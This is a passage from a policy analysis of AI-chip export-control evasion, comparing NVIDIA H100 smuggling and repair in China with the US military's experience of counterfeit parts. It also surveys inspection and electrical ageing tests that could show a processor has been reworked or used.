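Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing NVIDIA AI processors that the United States had banned from sale to China, chiefly H100s and A100s. One company told Reuters that it handled up to 500 AI chips a month.

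At that rate, one company would repair 6,000 in a year, close to the roughly 7,000 chips that Hsu agreed to buy. The rate is the company's own figure and a maximum, but it is still strong evidence that many restricted processors are in use in China and that their owners want to keep them running.

A report of AI chips being repaired does not show that anyone transplanted a processor, because "chip" in such reports generally means the whole card or server module, as it does in much of the policy debate. A technician can replace a fan, repair a power circuit or diagnose a memory fault without removing the processor from its board. The customer may also get back the same board with the same sticker, in which case the repair does not affect tracking.

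Some of these companies may well move processors to new boards when the original board is beyond repair. A working H100 is too valuable to throw away, since Hsu was paying about $22,500 for each one before any smuggler's markup. This is an inference from incentives, however, and Reuters' figures don't separate transplants from other repairs.

### Memory taken from other packages

Chinese companies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their AI processors, and nearly all of it comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of standalone HBM to China. HBM already packaged with a processor fell under different rules, which depended largely on the processor's capabilities.

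SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, believes that suppliers used this difference to ship HBM to China in packages with a cheap, weak processor. It believes they designed the packages so that the memory could be harvested for Huawei's AI chips.

The claim is an inference by SemiAnalysis, and there is less evidence for it than for the gaming conversions. SemiAnalysis studies supply chains closely, and the rules left room for such a trade. But no court has tested the claim, and shipping data alone could not prove what happened to the packages after they arrived.

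If SemiAnalysis is right, a registry of AI chips would have missed the trade, because such registries list powerful processors and the processor in these packages was too weak to qualify. The valuable part was the memory, which the proposed registries list only as a component of other hardware.

Laboratories have examined the Huawei chips where this memory would have ended up. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had taken apart samples of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's main AI processor, and found processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and HBM made by Samsung and SK Hynix. This physical evidence is stronger than anything else known about where that chip's parts came from.

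It identifies the manufacturer of each part, but not who held the part afterwards. A memory stack would be identified as Samsung's whether it came from stock that Huawei bought legally before the restrictions, through a distributor, or out of one of the packages that SemiAnalysis describes.

In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Reuters reported that TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

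The teardown showed which factory had made the die, and TSMC's order records pointed to a customer, Sophgo. The silicon did not show how the die got from Sophgo's order into a Huawei product, or how many companies held it on the way. TSMC could recognise the chip by its design without knowing which individual die it was looking at. A complete list of die identifiers was therefore not needed to find the customer, and it would not have been enough to trace the die's path to Huawei.

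### How much hardware was involved

The largest known diversions moved whole servers. The Super Micro indictment involves $2.5 billion, more than fifteen times the $160 million in Hsu's case, and prosecutors do not describe anyone dismantling the servers. In October 2026, US agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling another $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Both the Super Micro and California cases are only allegations so far.

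| What people changed | Known size | Best evidence | Did processors change boards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on baseboards (Gatekeeper) | About $30 million of goods detained | Allegation, though Hsu admitted related smuggling | No |
| Labels on replica servers (Super Micro) | Thousands of replicas, covering for part of $2.5 billion in sales | Allegation, though Sun admitted conspiracy | No |
| Boards and coolers of gaming cards | No dependable total | Direct reporting | Yes |
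| Faulty parts of AI cards and modules | Up to 500 a month at one company | Direct reporting | Not shown |
| Packages around HBM | Unknown | Analyst inference | No, the memory moved |

None of these sources documents an H100-class package being moved to a different board, but some such transplants have probably happened. The gaming conversions show that Chinese workshops can routinely transplant large processors, and the repair trade shows that H100s and A100s reach people with similar skills.

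This may be because smugglers have not needed to do it. A gaming card has to be rebuilt before it fits well in a server, whereas an H100 already comes on a board made for one. Removing the chip would add cost and risk destroying it, with very little benefit as long as a new sticker or a false invoice gets the whole board across the border. Stricter checks on boards could make removal more worthwhile. Hsu's first shipment reached Hong Kong on false paperwork, and the alleged relabelling came only after agents had stopped a later one.

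The absence of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody outside China regularly examines the H100s already there, and a repairer has no reason to disclose that a processor has a new board. Laboratory methods can sometimes detect such rework, but only if the laboratory has the hardware.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes the size of Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the hundred thousand or more processors that the largest AI developers want. Such schemes could still supply research institutes or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. A few repair shops could plausibly transplant enough processors for one of these smaller buyers.

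The Super Micro case presents a different problem because, if prosecutors are right, the servers reached China with every processor on its original board and every electronic identifier still in place. Die-level and board-level registries would have held equally accurate records of them, but an inspector would have been checking the stickers on the replicas in a warehouse in Southeast Asia.

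## What did defence buyers learn from recycled and remarked chips?

Nobody has documented an H100 transplant, but the US military has long dealt with simpler chips moved from one board to another. Its contractors bought chips sold as new, installed them in aircraft, and later discovered that some had come from old equipment.

Military equipment is vulnerable to recycled and remarked chips because it is used long after its parts go out of production. A manufacturer may make a chip for only 18 months, while the aircraft that needs it stays in service for 18 years or more. Once the manufacturer and its authorised distributors have run out, a repairer has to try independent distributors, which resell parts without a contract with the manufacturer.

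Some of what these distributors sold had started as scrap. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a November 2011 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, describes how discarded electronics from the United States and elsewhere went to Shantou, in southern China, where workers stripped the boards by hand, cleaned the chips and remarked them. Tom Sharpe, whose company SMT Corporation tests parts and sells them to defence contractors, visited in 2008 and saw components drying on a riverbank and bins of expensive brand-name chips ready for remarking. People there seemed to regard the work as recycling. Traders sold the chips online and in the markets of nearby Shenzhen, and told foreign buyers that they were new.

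Many of these chips worked, at least at first. Xilinx, an American chipmaker whose products counterfeiters often copied, told the committee that nobody could predict how much longer such a part would last.

### From Shenzhen to the aircraft

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked large contractors and some of their testing companies to report every suspected counterfeit part they had found in 2009 and 2010. They reported about 1,800 cases involving more than a million parts. These are only the cases those companies noticed, so they don't show what share of military chips was counterfeit. More than 650 companies had supplied the parts, according to the committee's summary of its final report (2012). Committee staff followed over 100 cases back through the supply chain and traced more than 70% of the suspect parts in those cases to China.

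In December 2009, an ice detector failed on a P-8A Poseidon, a Boeing 737 adapted for hunting submarines. A chip had fallen out of its socket and was rattling around inside the detector. BAE Systems, which made the detector, examined dozens more chips from the same batch. Some that should have been identical were different sizes, and the company concluded that the chips were used parts remarked as new.

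BAE had bought about 300 of these chips from Tandex Test Labs in California, which it had hired to find them and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex had bought them from a company in Florida, which had bought them from an affiliate of a Shenzhen trader. By the time the chips reached Shenzhen, they presumably could no longer be traced to Xilinx, the original maker. BAE was relying on Tandex's tests to make up for that missing history, but Tandex screened only the first 50 chips and sent the rest without inspecting them.

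The second case concerned cockpit displays for the C-27J, a military transport plane. In November 2010 the displays' manufacturer, L-3 Display Systems, noticed that the failure rate of one memory chip had risen from 8.5% to 27%. A laboratory identified the chips as suspect counterfeits. L-3 had bought them through a California distributor from Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen. Hong Dark had chosen 18 chips for testing, and when those passed, L-3 accepted more than 10,000 others from the company without further tests.

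By then L-3 had fitted chips from the suspect batch to more than 500 displays, according to the hearing, or more than 400, according to the final report as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. L-3's divisions had also received over 28,000 other parts from Hong Dark, at least half of which were suspect. Nobody knew whether the rest were authentic, and L-3 had not yet identified which military systems might contain them. A register of where each part was installed would have identified those systems, even if nobody knew whether the parts were authentic.

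In a third case, suspect transistors changed hands five times before a Raytheon subcontractor bought them for the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter, the SH-60B. Along the way, a Massachusetts company sent them to a recycler as scrap, in a mixed 72-pound lot. The recycler also sold parts, and it sold these as new because they seemed to be in their original packaging. Two later customers rejected other parts from the lot, and a laboratory told the recycler that they were suspect. The recycler did not warn the subcontractor.

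In all three cases, the companies could say who had sold them the parts, but no one had combined their records until Senate staff went through more than 100,000 pages of documents. The reconstructed trails still ended with a seller in Shenzhen, and the Chinese government refused to let the staff into mainland China to trace the parts further.

### Sixteen undercover purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, investigated the market by buying parts. For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), its investigators invented a company with a website and a fictitious owner and employees. They applied to join three internet platforms that sell hard-to-find military parts. Two admitted the company, and none of the three contacted its references.

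The investigators then asked for new parts in their original packaging and made 16 purchases:

| What GAO asked for | Purchases | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Real part numbers that were obsolete or rare | 7 | 7 suspect counterfeits |
| Real part numbers with dates after production had ended | 5 | 5 suspect counterfeits |
| Part numbers that had never existed | 4 | 4 parts supplied under the invented numbers |

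SMT Corporation, Sharpe's company, examined the first 12 purchases with up to nine kinds of test, including X-rays and opening the chip packages to look at the dies. It found signs of remarking throughout. One memory chip contained dies from a competitor of the manufacturer named in its markings. GAO didn't have the last four purchases tested because there was no genuine version to compare them with.

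GAO warned that the sample was too small to show how common counterfeits were. It had also picked sellers from the lowest bidders, which probably made bad parts more likely. SMT had some interest in the outcome, since it sells tested parts to worried buyers, but the manufacturers confirmed that the dates were impossible. One manufacturer had last shipped its chip in 2003, yet the samples were marked 2007.

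The sellers in these purchases offered no documented link to a manufacturer, and GAO's buyers deliberately did not ask for one. Manufacturers' production records were still enough to expose at least nine of the 16 purchases without opening any packages. A complete list of AI dies could help in the same way, because a number that no factory had issued would not appear on it. However, a recycled part with a plausible number and date would pass this check.

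### Rules about sellers

The U.S. Congress responded with section 818 of the 2012 defence authorisation act, signed in December 2011. Under the resulting rules, described in GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), large contractors had to maintain systems for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronics, report suspect parts within 60 days, and require their subcontractors to have such systems too. In most circumstances, large contractors could no longer charge the government for replacing counterfeit parts. Before that, taxpayers had paid nearly $2.7 million to replace suspect memory chips in the computers of one missile system.

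The rules did not directly bind smaller prime contractors, although two large ones told GAO that much of the risk came from smaller suppliers. Some subcontractors also insisted that the requirements didn't apply to them.

The simplest protection was to buy from the maker or its authorised distributors whenever possible. In November 2012, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Public Comments* (2012) said that for about 40% of the counterfeits in one industry database that year, buyers had gone elsewhere even though authorised sources had the genuine parts available.

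The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90% of the military's repair parts, keeps two lists of approved suppliers for parts that no authorised source sells. When GAO reviewed the lists, one had 39 distributors that could document a part's history back to its maker. The other had 20 that could sell parts without a complete history if they tested the parts to the agency's standards. The agency audits companies on both lists.

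These rules mostly concern the seller's identity rather than the chip's. That makes sense for a buyer who mainly wants to avoid bad parts, but it gives investigators little help with a chip that has already left the approved supply chain.

### Reports that nobody filed

A company that finds a counterfeit can warn others through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a database run by the Defense Department. GIDEP received 271 reports in 2009 and 2010, when reporting was still voluntary. Attention from Congress then produced a brief surge. Defense News (2016) gives the totals as just over 250 in fiscal year 2011, around 125 in 2012, and about 50 or fewer in each of the next three years. The numbers stayed low even though reporting became compulsory for defence agencies in 2013 and for large contractors in 2014.

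Contractors told GAO that they were finding fewer counterfeits because they had become more careful about their suppliers. This is probably part of the explanation, but DLA filed only nine reports in five years, despite its central role in buying parts. GAO also found that officials had labelled 268 reports in a Navy-run quality database as suspect counterfeits, and only ten of these had clearly reached GIDEP.

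Agencies and contractors had reasons not to report suspect parts. DLA first described a suspect part as failing to meet its specification, then waited for a criminal investigation that could take five to seven years. Some contractors feared that a supplier would sue them, even though section 818 gave them legal protection if they had made a reasonable effort to check the part. Almost half of all GIDEP reports left out the supplier's name, and government agencies withheld 29 of their own 43 reports from industry.

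ERAI, a company that runs a similar database, received over 4,000 reports during the same period, more than seven times as many as GIDEP. ERAI's data also cover commercial electronics, and GAO did not check their reliability, so the comparison is rough. But ERAI and agency officials both said the main reason for the difference was that ERAI accepts anonymous reports.

The duty to report has since spread beyond defence. The Department of Energy's reporting requirements (2025) include a clause from the general federal procurement rules about faulty items.

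In ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*, Akhoundov counted 748 suspect or faulty parts in 2025, 29% fewer than the 1,055 Akhoundov counted in the *2024 Annual Report*. Most of the fall comes from one batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in 2024; without it, the decrease would have been about 7%. Roughly 69% of the 2025 parts were suspected counterfeits, and 36% were still in production. Independent distributors and test laboratories filed four-fifths of the reports, while companies that make finished equipment filed less than 1%.

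Global chip sales grew by about a quarter in 2025, so one might have expected more counterfeits. Akhoundov suggests that much of the growth was in high-end AI parts, which are harder to counterfeit. That is plausible, but the counterfeit figures depend on buyers noticing a problem and complaining, so they would not include a stolen or smuggled AI processor that works properly.

### Marking chips with DNA

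DLA also tried to make the chips themselves identifiable. From November 2012, it required anyone selling it individual microcircuits to mark them with plant DNA unique to the supplier, usually mixed into ink. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) says that trials had marked about 14,000 parts at an American manufacturer and more than 350,000 at a large factory abroad, and that an independent laboratory had tried to defeat the mark and failed.

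The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that marking would cost manufacturers "millions and millions of dollars" and make them depend on a single supplier of the material, Applied DNA Sciences. It also argued that the mark would identify only the last one or two companies to handle a part, even if the part had been on the market for years. The association's members had an interest in opposing the plan because they would have borne much of the cost, but the last argument is hard to answer, since a mark added late in a chip's life doesn't reveal where the chip was before.

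Setting up DNA marking cost each distributor over $50,000, according to *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components*, a blog post by the distributor AERI. DLA reimbursed suppliers for their licences, which became expensive as more suppliers joined. In December 2014 it dropped the requirement for suppliers to mark chips and began marking them in its own laboratory in Ohio, Circuits Assembly reported. DLA said supplier marking had deterred counterfeiters but added cost and delay, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2014). Military Embedded Systems reported that authorised suppliers still thought the scheme was a waste of public money, though one welcomed the lower prices and faster deliveries that followed the change.

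At the time of GAO's 2016 review, the laboratory was marking about 85,000 chips a year. It inspected each chip and checked its paperwork before applying the mark, which staff could later scan to find the supplier and lot number. DLA has since asked companies for new or alternative technologies that can trace a chip to its vendor once it is out of its packaging. GAO also described SHIELD, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to put a tiny identifying chip inside each part during manufacture.

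Such a mark would stay with a chip in a transplant. But DLA's original requirement exempted chips already mounted on boards, so it would have exempted an H100 sold on its server card.

### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, ran at least 19 companies and about 25 Amazon and eBay storefronts that sold whole network devices as new Cisco products. According to the US Justice Department, his suppliers in China and Hong Kong altered older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of them discarded, to look like newer and more expensive models. They also added components to some of the devices to get around Cisco's checks for genuine hardware.

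The equipment reached hospitals, schools and the military, including systems that supported fighter jets and attack helicopters. Aksoy pleaded guilty in 2023, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

This was remarking applied to whole boards. A genuine Cisco board could carry a false model name, much as a genuine chip from Shantou could carry a false date. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments of counterfeit Cisco goods bound for Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent him seven letters demanding that he stop. He kept selling for years because enough shipments got through and enough customers bought from an online shop without checking the devices with Cisco.

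### How far the comparison goes

At the 2011 hearing, committee chairman Carl Levin told contractors, investigators and troops that they were "all on the same side of this battle". The contractors had been slow to report what they found, but they didn't want used chips in their aircraft and could refuse a part if they knew it was doubtful.

The buyer of a smuggled H100 may not be a victim, and laboratory tests would only reassure such a buyer that the chip is genuine. A list of approved sellers would have little effect, because the buyer has already decided not to use them. Under Section 818, the US government put pressure on contractors by refusing to pay for their mistakes, but it isn't paying for the smuggled chip, so it has no payment to withhold.

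Failures also exposed many of the defence cases. The P-8A's chip fell out of its socket, L-3's memory chips failed in growing numbers, and many of Aksoy's devices malfunctioned. The owner of a transplanted H100 has no reason to send it to a laboratory while it works, and can take it to a repair shop in Shenzhen if it breaks.

The lessons about records and reporting carry over better, because they concern companies that are trying to obey the law, or at least need to appear to. A registry of AI chips would depend on cloud companies and exporters to report sales, losses and suspicious customers. These companies would have the same reasons to stay silent as the defence contractors, including fear of lawsuits, embarrassment and investigations that drag on for years. The defence experience suggests that even if reports are compulsory, someone has to check that they arrive, and people who report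 promptly need protection. The SH-60B case suggests that the registry would also have to warn everyone who bought from a suspect batch.

AI chips should be easier to track than defence chips in some respects. The Pentagon had to deal with hundreds of suppliers and chips that had been out of production for years. Far fewer companies make advanced AI processors, and their production records are recent. The processors are also expensive enough to justify individual attention. The $50,000 a distributor might have spent to join the DNA scheme would buy only about two H100s at the price in Hsu's smuggling case.

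The comparison with defence buyers works best for an honest company buying used AI processors. Like a defence contractor, it would want to know whether a processor is stolen, worn out or on the wrong board, and it could refuse to buy one that is. If it could look up the die identifier in a registry before paying, it would have a reason to power up the hardware and read the identifier. The regulator could then learn of a mismatch without an inspector having to find the chip first.

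## Can inspection and electrical tests show that a chip has been removed or used before?

Even if a buyer could look up a used AI processor in a registry, the entry wouldn't show whether anybody had moved it to another board since the last update. A laboratory can look for signs of a move by examining the package and solder for rework, which means removing, replacing or resoldering parts on a board. It can also look for signs of earlier use by measuring whether the transistors have slowed, because transistors wear with use.

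For an AI chip, only rework is direct evidence of a transplant. Wear is a separate finding, because an H100 can run for three years on its original card and become worn without having been reworked, while one moved to a new card in its first week shows rework and almost no wear. Defence buyers seldom had to separate the two, because a chip from a scrapped board usually showed both.

### Examining the package

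Laboratories usually start with a simple microscope. In the first examination Guin and colleagues describe, the inspector works at less than ten times magnification, recording every marking and checking the package and its metal contacts. Their examples include faint white traces of old text under a new marking, and the outline of a heat sink on an Intel chip, which showed that the chip had already been in a machine. A heat-sink mark would mean little on a used H100, because every working H100 runs under a cooler.

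X-rays can reveal a missing or cracked die, a die of the wrong size, or broken wires inside a closed package. The inspector compares the image with one of a known genuine part, called a golden sample, or with images of other parts from the same batch if no golden sample is available. X-ray tomography combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional model. This helps when layers overlap, as they would in an AI processor with stacks of memory dies and a dense grid of solder balls underneath.

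Acoustic microscopy maps ultrasound echoes from each depth of a part immersed in water or alcohol. Air reflects sound very differently from solid material, so cracks and gaps between layers stand out. Lower frequencies reach deeper into the package but give a coarser picture.

X-ray fluorescence identifies elements by the pattern of radiation it makes each one emit. One laboratory compared a part removed from a board with known good samples and found that the coating on the removed part's contacts was thicker and contained some lead. Infrared spectroscopy identifies compounds by the light they absorb, and can find residues from cleaning or refinishing.

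Opening the package gives the best view of the die. An inspector can then examine the silicon's surface under an electron microscope and test the strength of the internal connections, but the part is normally useless afterwards.

| Method | What it observes | Does the part survive? | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical examination | Markings, scratches, contacts, residue | Yes | Whether a repairer or a fraudster left the marks |
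| X-ray and tomography | Dies, wires and solder inside or under the package | Yes | How long a correct-looking die has been in use |
| Acoustic microscopy | Cracks, gaps and separated layers | Yes, though it gets wet | Whether rework, ordinary use or a factory fault caused a gap |
| Material analysis | Elements and compounds in the contacts and package | Usually | Who applied the material, and when |
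| Opening the package | The die's surface and connections | No | Who owned the part |

Defence buyers could destroy a few cheap chips in testing to judge a batch. This works badly for AI processors, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and may have different histories even within one shipment. If a laboratory opens one H100 and finds nothing wrong, it learns little about the other seven on the same baseboard.

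### The standard for suspect parts

The main standard for this kind of testing is *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It sets out test procedures, workmanship criteria and minimum training. It applies when a buyer decides to use parts with no documented history back to the manufacturer, or parts from a broker or independent distributor. A used H100 from an unofficial reseller would be covered. The current edition is a revision, *AS6171A* (2018).

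Separate documents cover different groups of tests. SAE International's *AS6171/2 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2016) deals with visual examination, remarking and surface texture. It focuses on components with metal leads, microcircuits, multi-chip modules and hybrids, and says other components may need further checks. An H100 is arguably a multi-chip module, so the document seems to cover it, but that doesn't show how well the checks work on such a large package.

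Few buyers can afford every test, so SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) gives laboratories a way to choose a series of tests that covers as many known counterfeit defects as possible within a set budget and time. It also lists the defects that the chosen series would miss or cover poorly, which helps a buyer decide how far to trust a clean result. The method excludes parts in the highest risk class from this trade-off, and it doesn't assess how well the tests find tampered devices.

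Guin and colleagues report that one laboratory called a chip counterfeit while another called the same chip authentic. They blame the reliance on experts' interpretation, since most physical tests involved little automation and had no agreed measure of success. Some tests also took more than eight hours per part. The disagreement dates from before SAE published AS6171, its standard for testing suspected counterfeit parts, so laboratories may be more consistent now.

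Automated image analysis could reduce reliance on individual judgement. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes how researchers use software to look for unexpected structures in optical, X-ray and electron-microscope images, often by laying the image over the chip's design. That helps a chipmaker more than a buyer or a customs laboratory, which probably doesn't have the design.

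*FedEDAuth* (2026) reviews two other automated approaches. One uses terahertz radiation, which passes through plastic but not metal, and software uses the resulting signals to distinguish genuine packages from counterfeits. The other flags a device when a model reconstructs its data poorly, and is 83% accurate. If that rate held for AI modules, the detector would mislabel about 170 of every 1,000. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are missed counterfeits and how many are false alarms.

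A detector trained to separate genuine packages from fakes may pass a transplanted H100 because the package is genuine. It would need training on examples of rework, including ordinary repairs.

### Why use slows a chip

Ordinary electrical tests check whether a chip works and whether its voltages, currents and timing stay within limits. SAE International's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* (2016) covers these tests, along with temperature cycling and burn-in, in which a laboratory runs a part under stress to bring out early failures. These tests can expose a false specification, as with a part described by Guin and colleagues that failed at −35 °C although it was rated for colder temperatures. But a used chip in good condition can pass all of them, so detecting use requires more sensitive measurements.

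A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. As *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (2024) explains, charge gradually builds up in the thin insulating layer at the gate and opposes that voltage, which raises the threshold and makes the transistor take longer to switch. The damage depends on temperature and on how long the transistor is active. Engineers first noticed it in older chips, but it also occurs in FinFETs, the type of transistor in the H100, and in the newer designs replacing them.

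Many tests measure this slowing with a ring oscillator, a loop containing an odd number of gates that each reverse the signal. The loop can never settle, so it keeps switching between 0 and 1. If it has N gates and each takes time d to respond, its frequency is:

frequency = 1 ÷ (2 × N × d)

If wear makes each gate 4% slower, the frequency falls by just under 4%. This drop is hard to detect because manufacturing variation makes some chips slower than others from the start, so a slow new chip can resemble a fast used one. The tests differ mainly in how they separate wear from this variation.

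### Comparing a chip with new ones

One solution is to measure many new chips and check whether a suspect part matches them. Huang, Carulli and Makris (2012), in *Parametric counterfeit IC detection via Support Vector Machines*, trained a classifier this way on new chips alone. They took 49 routine factory measurements on each of 313 microprocessors from different production lots, then repeated them at four points during burn-in, which stood in for use. After training on half of the new chips, the classifier distinguished new chips from aged ones without error.

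Chipmakers already collect these measurements, so the method requires no extra circuitry. But burn-in is much more uniform than real use, where one customer may run a chip constantly and another may leave it idle. All three researchers also helped write the Guin survey, which calls the early results encouraging but says more research is needed.

Path-delay fingerprinting times signals along selected routes through a chip. A tester raises the clock speed until a signal arrives too late, then compares the delays with those of new chips. In a simulation that Guin and colleagues describe, one route was about 10% slower after one year of use and 17% slower after four. In another simulation, the method distinguished every chip with three months of use from the new ones.

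Both simulations used 45-nanometre technology, which is much older than the H100's. They show that the idea is sound, but they can't establish an error rate for real chips. Guin and colleagues also warn that the measurements of new and used chips may overlap when manufacturing variation is large.

### Building in a sensor

A chip can include a built-in reference for detecting its own wear. *Detection of Recovered Integrated Circuits*, a patent application, describes a sensor with two matching ring oscillators. One runs while the chip is in use, and the other stays off until somebody tests the chip. The two start with similar frequencies, so a large difference later indicates wear.

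In simulations of 1,000 chips, the sensor detected every chip with about a month of use. When the inventors assumed much greater manufacturing variation, it missed some of the one-month chips but none with six months of use. They also aged 15 real test chips for 80 hours at 135 °C and 1.8 volts instead of 1.2. Three sensor designs each detected all 15, while two other oscillators detected 13 and 12.

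Fifteen chips are too few to establish a very high detection rate. A sensor that detected only 82% of used chips would have about a 5% chance of detecting all 15. Heat and high voltage also cause months of wear in a few days, but may not reproduce every effect of normal use.

Guin and colleagues describe another kind of sensor that counts clock cycles and stores the total in memory that nobody can erase. Its reading doesn't depend on how quickly the transistors age. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Threat of Supply Chain Insecurity*, Tehranipoor, who co-wrote the survey, calls such an "odometer" extremely cheap and says more companies seem willing to include one. He has worked on these sensors himself, so he has some stake in their success.

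Sensors can also help buyers detect recycled batches. *Detection of fraudulently recycled integrated circuits*, a thesis based on simulated 65-nanometre chips, calculates that a random sample of 130 chips is enough to identify a recycled batch at a 1% significance level. This would suit a contractor buying 10,000 memory chips, but not an inspector checking a single H100.

### Comparing one part of a chip with another

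Researchers have also looked for wear in chips without sensors, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after manufacture. *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (Isaka, Shintani and colleagues, 2022) relies on neighbouring regions of a new die running at similar speeds. If an earlier owner's circuit occupied only part of the chip, that part will have slowed more than the area next to it.

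They bought 35 Xilinx FPGAs from different distributors at different times and filled each with 42,112 ring oscillators. They then ran circuits on nine of the chips for between one and six hours at 135 °C. To convert this into normal use at 40 °C, they used a standard formula, in which temperatures are in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant:

acceleration = exp[(0.5 eV ÷ k) × (1/313 − 1/408)] ≈ 75

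One hour in the heat therefore equals about 75 hours, or three days, of normal use, and six hours equals about 18 days. Transistors partly recover while a chip is off, and a used part would normally spend some time in storage before resale, so the researchers waited five days before measuring the chips again.

The method identified eight of the nine aged chips and missed one that had run for only an hour. It wrongly flagged none of the 35 chips when they were new, though a test that wrongly flags 8% of new chips would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. These results are impressive for chips with so little use, but the researchers reported the threshold that worked best on these chips, so a buyer testing unfamiliar ones should expect more errors.

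Isaka and colleagues also tried an earlier method on the same chips. It had worked well in its original tests, but it missed all nine aged chips even when it used every oscillator. They think this is because the original tests aged chips for longer and did not include a rest period. A published detection rate may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers simulated use.

### Reading wear from memory

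Static memory, which most processors contain, can also show wear. Each memory cell has two halves, and small manufacturing differences between them determine whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1 when the power comes on. In a new chip, about half the cells start as each value. Storing a 0 for a long time wears the two halves unevenly and makes the cell more likely to start as a 1. Software tends to store more zeros than ones, so years of use can increase the share of cells that start as a 1.

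In *Silicon Dating* (2020), Williams, Lind and colleagues tested this on microcontrollers, small chips that run devices such as industrial controllers. They measured 18 new chips and aged five for 156 hours at 80 °C and a raised voltage, which they equated with five years of use. They used the results to simulate 1,000 new chips and 1,000 used ones.

The test correctly labelled 84% of the simulated chips without information about the software they had run, and 92% with it. With equal numbers of new and used chips, these results imply that the test wrongly flagged about 17% of the new chips in the first case and 8% in the second. For chips with about five months of use, accuracy fell to 73% and 83%, respectively. Accuracy also varied considerably with the software.

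*Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports much lower error rates. Its method focuses on the memory cells most sensitive to ageing, and it kept both false alarms and missed detections below one in 10,000 after only nine days of ageing. Error rates this small are normally estimated with a statistical model, because measuring them directly would require testing tens of thousands of chips.

Some memory tests also require measurements from when the chip was new. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method that uses these measurements to choose which cells to check later. The paper notes that earlier studies relied on artificial ageing. It instead examines devices that aged in real deployments and tries to estimate how long each had been in use. This is closer to what an inspector would face, though a microcontroller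 in a test network is under much less stress than a processor training AI models.

*FedEDAuth* reviews a method for chips that never went through such measurements. A tester ages the chip briefly, observes how the pattern of memory errors changes, and estimates from this how much the chip has already been used. The method needs no trusted new chip for comparison, which would help if a manufacturer refused to provide one.

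### What would change for an AI processor

These experiments mostly used microcontrollers, FPGAs, small test chips and a microprocessor. An AI processor in a large multi-die package would be harder to test in some ways and easier in others.

One problem would be access to suitable circuits inside the chip. Anyone with an FPGA can fill it with ring oscillators, but a GPU's circuits are fixed. Guin and colleagues note that manufacturers generally disable outside access to their chips' detailed test circuits before sale. A laboratory would therefore probably need NVIDIA's help or a sensor built into the die. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the vast majority of new chips had no circuits for detecting age.

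The package also contains dies from different factories. In an H100, the processor and the five stacks of memory may wear at different rates over the same number of hours, so a tester would need a separate baseline for each type of die. The memory on a rebuilt gaming card may come from several older cards. If one memory chip shows much more wear than its neighbours, somebody has probably replaced some of the memory.

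Heavy use should make wear easier to find. Isaka and colleagues detected wear equivalent to six days at 40 °C, whereas a data-centre GPU may run hot for years. But nearly every GPU in a working data centre would therefore test as used, so the result would not show whether anyone had moved it. The test would be useful mainly when a seller claimed that the processor was new.

Comparing a chip's wear with usage records could be more informative. When a chip is transplanted, the old board's log of operating time stays with that board. A heavily worn processor on a board that has recorded only 50 hours of operation would suggest that the two have not always been together. If a company says a processor has trained models for three years but the silicon appears new, an inspector would have reason to ask whether it is the registered processor. Both comparisons need a reasonably precise estimate of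 use, but most of the experiments only sorted chips into new and used.

### Twenty reworked modules among 1,000

Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 server modules, 20 of which have been reworked. The test flags 90% of the reworked modules and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are invented, but the 5% false-alarm rate is lower than both rates implied by Williams and colleagues' simulations.

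| | Reworked | Not reworked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. The test is fairly accurate, but there are so many ordinary modules that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

Catching all 20 reworked modules would barely help, because still only 29% of the alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that figure to about 65%. Researchers often emphasise the share of used chips they detect, but the false-alarm rate matters more to an inspector screening mostly ordinary modules.

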